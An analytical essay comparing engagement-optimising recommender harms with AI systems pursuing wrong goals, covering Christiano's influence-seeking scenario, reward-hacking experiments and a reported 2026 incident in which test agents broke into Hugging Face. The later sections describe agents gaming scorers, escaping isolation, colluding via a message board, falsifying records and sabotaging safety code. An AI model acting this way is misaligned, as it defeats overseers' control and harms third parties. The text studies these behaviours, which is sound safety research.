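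Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while far fewer would match what its developers intended. But training changes successful policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He considers it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would nearly always appear even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

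At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful. Some might fail visibly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. The main danger begins once society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, leaving people with many capable systems they couldn't get rid of. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated institutions under them ignore it.

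### Why proxy harms need not stay small

Three things have limited the harm from feeds and chatbots. These products take up only part of people's lives. Journalists, researchers and courts can find out what the products do from information the companies don't control. And when enough people object, someone can change the product. In Christiano's gradual story, all three limits weaken because similar optimisation spreads to the institutions that would notice and correct problems.

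Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report half of them. The city gives its police an AI system that optimises for fewer reported burglaries. The system makes reporting more difficult, so residents report only 30% of burglaries. Burglaries rise to 1,200 because the police neglect prevention, but reported burglaries fall from 500 to 360. Anyone who relies on the official figure will think the system is working, and may give it more to do. The city could discover the rise by surveying victims, as long as no system is also optimising the survey results.

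*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people, and that this need is another limit that could disappear. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so a business usually has to please consumers who earn their money by working. If AI systems did most of the work, that reason to serve people would weaken. A state that raised its taxes from AI companies would likewise have less reason to listen to its citizens.

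In the Kleinberg model, a platform that optimises for engagement eventually loses its users if it makes its content too moreish, which limits how badly it can treat them. A company that earned its money mainly by trading with other automated companies would not face this limit. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the worst governments of the past depended on human labour and tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. They think AI could remove that constraint too.

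The economist Robin Hanson disputes Christiano's story in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. An AI system that works for someone is an agent in the economist's sense, like an employee or a lawyer. Agents can gain at their employer's expense when the employer can't see everything they know and do. Hanson thinks it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the value the agents produce. For example, if an agent produces 100 units of value and the employer loses 10 of them, a more capable agent might produce 1,000 and the employer might lose 100, leaving 900 instead of 90 (the numbers are ours). For people to end up worse off, losses would have to grow much faster than value. According to Hanson, nothing in the large economic literature on agents suggests this. Its models find only modest losses, even though they usually assume perfectly rational agents.

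Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, who needs people to manage a kingdom. He suspects the child would be better off with more capable managers.

This is a serious objection to the idea that smarter systems are automatically more harmful. But Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including easy coordination between agents and actions hidden from both employers and other agents. A monarch's ministers are rivals who can expose one another, whereas thousands of copies of a single AI model might coordinate much better and work too quickly for any person to follow. So the economic literature gives some reason to worry about these conditions, even if intelligence alone is harmless.

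People could also become richer and still lose control, which Hanson's scaling argument doesn't rule out. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth but have less and less say over the economy. In the example, the employer would have 900 units but no longer decide how the business runs.

A different objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, lesser harms from AI, such as manipulation and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, since people have repeatedly organised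 to resist or redirect inventions.

Social media did meet resistance, in the form of leaked documents, lawsuits and regulation, which supports Jedlička. But the resistance was slow and only partly effective. More than eight years passed between Facebook's decision to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions" and Meta's settlement with the states, which left the default ranking unchanged. Whether such resistance could keep up with more capable systems depends on how quickly those systems spread. Jedlička doesn't predict a smooth correction either, and expects that conflict over AI could itself cause some of the most serious disruption.

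### The case that these are the same problem

A feed that maximises watch time and an AI system that pursues an unintended goal both optimise something other than what people want. Both may look successful until the target and people's interests diverge. Stanford (2026) reports a current example from X, where posts at odds with users' stated values were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, argues that fears of "AI Doom" mostly take what people already worry about "one step further". He would like people who worry about present harms to work with those who worry about future ones.

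Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) reports the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's argument that the superintelligent AI feared in Silicon Valley reflects Silicon Valley's own capitalism. In his words, its capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agrees that companies and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers. He writes that Facebook is made up of people who know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligence would probably be in a similar position. However, he denies that the resemblance makes fear of AI absurd. He compares it to the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants,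 which doesn't show that nobody will ever build such a plant.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang, whose main subject was capitalism. But one reader quoted a passage in which Chiang does question the fear of AI, saying that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could take almost any form, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. This is a fair challenge to anyone who argues from the analogy alone, because the market pressure that pushes companies to pursue profit may have no equivalent that makes an AI system pursue a single goal relentlessly. Christiano tries to give a reason to expect one by describing how training could select for influence-seeking.

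If the case for continuity is right, methods that fix feeds might also help to control more capable systems, as Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argue in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019). Both problems require researchers to learn values from limited human feedback, to interpret what people say they want, and to build systems that withstand manipulation. Recommenders already have billions of users and determined attackers, so researchers can quickly find out which ideas fail, and lose little when they do. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the larger problem, but allowed that the true figure might be 0.1% or 90%.

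The most damaging objection, which appears in their own list of risks, is that a method might work on recommenders but fail on AI systems above some level of capability, after its earlier success had given people false confidence. For example, a long-term control group can show what a feed does to its users because the feed doesn't detect the experiment. The same comparison could mislead researchers if a system recognised the experiment and behaved well until it ended. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking systems to an immune system, and makes the related point that they work only as long as the people or programs behind them understand more than the systems they are trying to catch.

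So the two kinds of harm can have the same structure and still need different remedies. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post that people who mainly want to align advanced AI should do whatever addresses that problem best. He didn't expect this to be work on recommenders.

### The case that they differ in kind

On the opposing view, the harms differ because a planner might resist correction. A company that discovers its ranker is harming people can try as many fixes as it needs, because the ranker will follow each new formula. If a planner has both a reason and the ability to prevent correction, its developers may need to get its goal right before they deploy it.

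Recommenders that plan over many steps weaken this contrast only slightly. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, writes that certain recommenders "try to manipulate" users. But the simulated systems behind this description changed users' tastes, not the decisions of the people who could retrain the systems.

Christiano raises a stronger objection. He writes that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. In his account of gradual failure, attempts at correction also meet resistance, although no single system need have planned it. Something like this already happens when a company's staff defend a metric. A ranker doesn't resist correction, but Facebook did when Zuckerberg declined to extend a change that might have reduced meaningful social interactions. Companies also lobby, appeal and settle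 lawsuits, and they can plan years ahead. The difference in kind looks much smaller if we compare an AI planner with the whole company instead of its ranking software.

Companies, however, consist of people who can disagree with their employer. Insiders leaked documents about Facebook's ranking and told reporters about ChatGPT's flattering update, and courts can question executives under oath. An AI system doing the same work might never leak a document, and nobody could threaten it with prison. As companies hand more of their decisions to AI, they may lose some of the people who have made it possible to correct a company that resists.

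This suggests that the boundary depends on how much a system's resistance relies on human cooperation, and companies can cross it gradually. A recommender run by people who may quit or talk to journalists is well on one side, and a capable planner that can hide its aims and keep running without human help is on the other. A highly automated company could fall anywhere in between.

### Comparing the size of the two harms

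Proxy harms are small for most users but affect a great many people. A capable system pursuing the wrong goal could kill everyone, but the probability is disputed. One rough way to compare the two is to calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for its expected loss to equal that of proxy harms. We did the arithmetic for this comparison ourselves.

Suppose a billion people each spend one hour a week on an app that they would rather have spent some other way. That comes to 52 billion hours a year, or about 5.9 million person-years. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive, who would otherwise have lived another 40 years each on average, would mean the loss of 320 billion person-years, about 54,000 times as much. An annual chance of 1 in 54,000 of such a catastrophe therefore has the same expected loss as one year of regretted hours.

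This treats a regretted hour as an hour of life lost, which is probably far too high for most hours. People who regret watching videos usually got some enjoyment from them, and few would choose to be unconscious for that hour instead. Many would also have spent the hour on something little better, such as another app. The result changes in proportion to how much of the hour's value one thinks a person has lost:

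| Share of an hour of life lost per regretted hour | Person-years lost per year | Annual chance of catastrophe with the same expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5.9 million | 1 in 54,000 |
| A tenth | 590,000 | 1 in 540,000 |
| A hundredth | 59,000 | 1 in 5.4 million |

The estimate of one hour a week is also uncertain and may be too low. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attributed 37 minutes a day to self-control problems, or 4.3 hours a week. If a billion people regretted that much time and each hour counted in full, the matching chance would rise to about 1 in 12,500. The calculation also leaves out harms that last beyond the hour, such as a suicide or a mental health crisis, which may matter more than the lost time.

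Vendrov and Nixon based an earlier estimate on the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which they put at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years a year. They assumed that a well-aligned recommender would make this time 1% better, so the loss was 1 million quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) annually. For advanced AI, they used an estimate of 3 billion such years annually from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which is 3,000 times as large.

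They described these numbers as very uncertain and said the figure for recommenders could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The upper end seems implausible for the time spent on the apps alone, since better recommendations would have to make each hour of use better by as much as a whole hour of healthy life. Recommenders would have to do considerable damage to the rest of people's lives to reach it. In 2021, Vendrov and Nixon accepted Shah's criticism that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was weak and speculative.

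Estimates of the risk from advanced AI depend even more on judgement. Christiano guessed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He was estimating how much of humanity's potential would be lost, not the chance that everyone dies. Treating his lower figure as a 10% chance of the catastrophe above, spread evenly over 50 years, would give a risk of about 1 in 500 a year. That is roughly 100 times the chance at which the two losses are equal, even if every regretted hour counts in full.

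Expected loss also ignores how the loss is distributed. Over 40 years, one regretted hour a week takes less than three months from each user, while the catastrophe takes 40 years from everybody. Some people think no number of small losses can add up to a single death, and would reject the comparison whatever the figures. Others think the loss of future generations matters as well. If 8 billion people would otherwise have been alive at any given time over the next 1,000 years, the matching chance falls from 1 in 54,000 to about 1 in 1.3 million.

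## Can gaming a metric grow into the pursuit of a wrong goal?

Proxy harms could lead to misaligned goal-pursuit, so the two may not be separate risks. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to raise a score, and the system finds that it can score well by cheating. It might learn only that trick, or it might learn something more general, such as a tendency to find out how it is scored and exploit whatever it finds. A capable system with that tendency could end up planning against its developers, even though they only meant to reward good work.

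This hypothesis has three steps. Take a coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests:

1. Gaming one task: the agent learns to end the program before the tests run, so that no test can fail.
2. Spread to other tasks: the agent also games tasks where this trick is useless, for instance by filling an essay with words that an automatic grader counts.
3. Planning: in an unfamiliar task, the agent works out how it will be scored and takes several steps to interfere with the scoring, although its developers have told it not to.

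Each step needs its own evidence. Trial and error can explain gaming in one task, and an agent that games many tasks may just have learned many tricks. To show planning, researchers would have to see the agent find a new way to raise its score after its usual tricks fail.

Researchers also look for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to cheat on coding tests might start giving malicious advice. This would be worrying, but it differs from planning to raise a score, since malicious advice may not raise the model's score.

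### Early experiments on spread

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering users about politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of these it also altered tests that might have revealed the change. A model that had not been through the series never edited its reward code in 100,000 attempts. At the trained model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times (our arithmetic).

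Gaming can spread from mild forms to serious ones, but it rarely did in this experiment. The researchers also arranged the tasks in order of increasing seriousness, which ordinary training might not do, and the model is now several generations old.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) trained models by imitation instead of reward, using over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming simple tasks, such as writing a poem. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), Taylor and colleagues filtered out anything harmful, yet OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still became more broadly misaligned. The models also gamed tasks they hadn't seen, including more realistic ones, but only some of the models misbehaved in other ways. Because these models copied an assistant that was already cheating, the study provides little evidence about what a model learns when it discovers cheating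 for itself.

### How the description of cheating changes its effects

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about some ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through documents added to its training data, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat and also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of cases.

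The researchers then changed the model's training instructions to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This method is called inoculation prompting.

One explanation is that models learn from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Training a model to break its instructions by cheating may therefore make it more like an untrustworthy character in general. If the instructions allow the behaviour, it no longer suggests bad character, just as looking things up in an open-book exam doesn't suggest dishonesty.

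If this is right, emergent misalignment is a bad character that the model picks up along with the cheating, not a stronger form of the drive to score well, and either could occur without the other. Inoculation prompting would then reduce the misalignment but not the cheating. It also doesn't help a customer who receives code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

### Replications and failures to replicate

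*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. The study used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a correct program would fail, and instructions that included hints about ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers measured broader misalignment by averaging ten scores. One score came from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, and another from a scenario where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment about as low as in models that didn't cheat.

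Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model described cheating more favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, those four runs would have the four highest scores by chance only once in 126 times.

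A developer therefore can't tell how training will change a model by asking what the model thinks of cheating. The documents did shape the outcome when they linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model had no reason to connect with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

Other replications have had mixed results. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open models of different sizes. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that cheating appeared consistently but broader misalignment did not, and that even the most affected models scored only about 4% to 12% on the team's overall measure. Jose and Stastny add that the team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has separately reported is sometimes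 less effective in longer training runs. By contrast, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* describes another 2026 study of open models, in which reinforcement learning caused more misalignment than imitation did with the same number of samples.

Yudelson and Ivanov's own experiment is the clearest failure to replicate. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of coding tasks that the models could game in many ways. They didn't tell the models about any of these tricks. One trick was to replace a basic program on the computer with a fake that always reported success.

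Both models came to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They also cheated more than before on new tasks, including a chess game and a puzzle about acquiring extra processors. But their results hardly changed on tests of broader misalignment, including the six that Anthropic had used. During part of GPT-OSS's training, Yudelson and Ivanov also told it that cheating was evil and that it must never cheat. If the way cheating is described determines how far its effects spread, this should have made the model more broadly misaligned. GPT-OSS soon went back to cheating, but its broader behaviour stayed much the same.

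The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them. The models exploited new tasks that resembled the training tasks, but on other tasks they often tried one idea and gave up. In a maze task, for example, they could have found the file that calculated their reward, but they usually didn't look for it. On the few occasions when they found it, they exploited it.

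Yudelson and Ivanov accept that longer or better training might have produced a more general drive. Both models became misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples, so they aren't immune. Together, the experiments give good evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks, but much less consistent evidence that it leads to other kinds of misbehaviour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. As proof, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI writes in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

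OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do, but it meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages in a shared internal system. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

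Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI hadn't set up this check, so they could have passed immediately by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to get around the check they expected. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort.

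Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The two accounts partly overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it.

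Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but the investigators found none that tried. Earlier reports had made the agents' behaviour sound more innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

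### Which steps the incident shows

OpenAI's report provides direct evidence that training rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another took control of its computer to change the time shown on a post, because the tools it had been given couldn't do this. OpenAI searched its records and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that probing of systems outside the task had increased during one of these runs.

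The agents then cheated in a test, so the behaviour seems to have spread beyond the tasks that first rewarded it. It may not have spread far, though, because agents had been leaving messages in the same internal system during training since May, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool. OpenAI also hasn't reported a comparison with an otherwise identical model that was never rewarded for cheating, so it's hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from those rewards.

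The evidence of planning is stronger than in any of the experiments. The agents divided up the work, changed their approach when something failed, and kept going for days. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the records contain faked results, though these were all small trials. The agents were working towards a passing score on tasks they often knew they couldn't do, a goal their developers did not intend. This fits the definition of misaligned goal-pursuit, at least while the test lasted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

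The incident doesn't show that the agents had a goal that would outlast the test, or that they would have fought their developers to keep it. They tried to deceive the automatic scorer and security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents tried to avoid detection by people. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working and waited. The investigation didn't cover what happened after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

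Some behaviour also doesn't fit a simple drive to score well. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of a good score, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. Their training in collaboration may explain this. The behaviour could also mean that a group of agents can pursue a score that no individual member expects to receive, which would make the group harder to control than its members.

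Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, which were too long for people to read in full. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Its summaries may therefore make the agents look better or more organised than they were.

### Sceptical readings

Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce the effect. Jose and Stastny's models could pass only by cheating, and their instructions included hints. When Yudelson and Ivanov left out the hints, the broader misalignment didn't appear. OpenAI's test encouraged cheating by accident. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. By our arithmetic, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. But people will probably also give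 agents impossible tasks in ordinary use without realising it.

The behaviour also depends heavily on the setting. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original rate. This suggests the behaviour is more like a habit that certain conditions bring out than a fixed goal. Many incidents could still remain, however. If the original rate were a hypothetical 10% of tasks, agents with the safer set-up would still break into outside systems in up to 1,000 of every million tasks.

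Habits can also look like goals to someone reading a record afterwards. Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system tries very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful ways to do that. This is plausible, but an agent that finds new ways to reach a goal is already planning, so the disagreement is about what the goal is. An agent that cared only about doing the task as its developers intended would have reported that the task was impossible, but many of these agents looked for a way to pass anyway.

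Users can come to harm even if gaming a metric never grows into the pursuit of a wrong goal. The simulated chatbots that encouraged gamblers did so because a few users rewarded it, and they didn't need a general drive to raise ratings. A company would be wrong to leave a harmful metric in place just because its system shows no sign of planning.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would train two groups of otherwise identical models on the same tasks, with the loopholes open for only one group. The researchers would tell neither group how to cheat, then test both on unfamiliar tasks with different kinds of scoring. If the group trained with loopholes cheated more across all these tasks, including ones where the models had to search for the scorer and try again after failing, that would suggest a general disposition. If the models cheated only where their old tricks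 worked, the toolkit explanation would be more plausible.

Researchers could also test whether agents cheat to complete the task or to get a good score. They could give agents impossible tasks and credibly tell half the agents that nobody will score the result. If those agents didn't cheat but the others did, the cheating agents were probably pursuing the score. If both groups broke rules equally often, persistence at the task would be a better explanation.

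METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could help answer the first question by retraining the research model without rewarding the cheating. If the new model behaved the same way, those rewards could not be the main cause. The strongest evidence for the hypothesis would be a model that learned to cheat in ordinary training and then hid this from its developers or resisted correction.

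Researchers would need to test a model many times before finding no reward tampering was strong evidence against it. By our calculation, if a model tampered with its reward as rarely as the one Denison and colleagues trained, they would have an 87% chance of seeing no tampering in 100 attempts, and would need about 2,200 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
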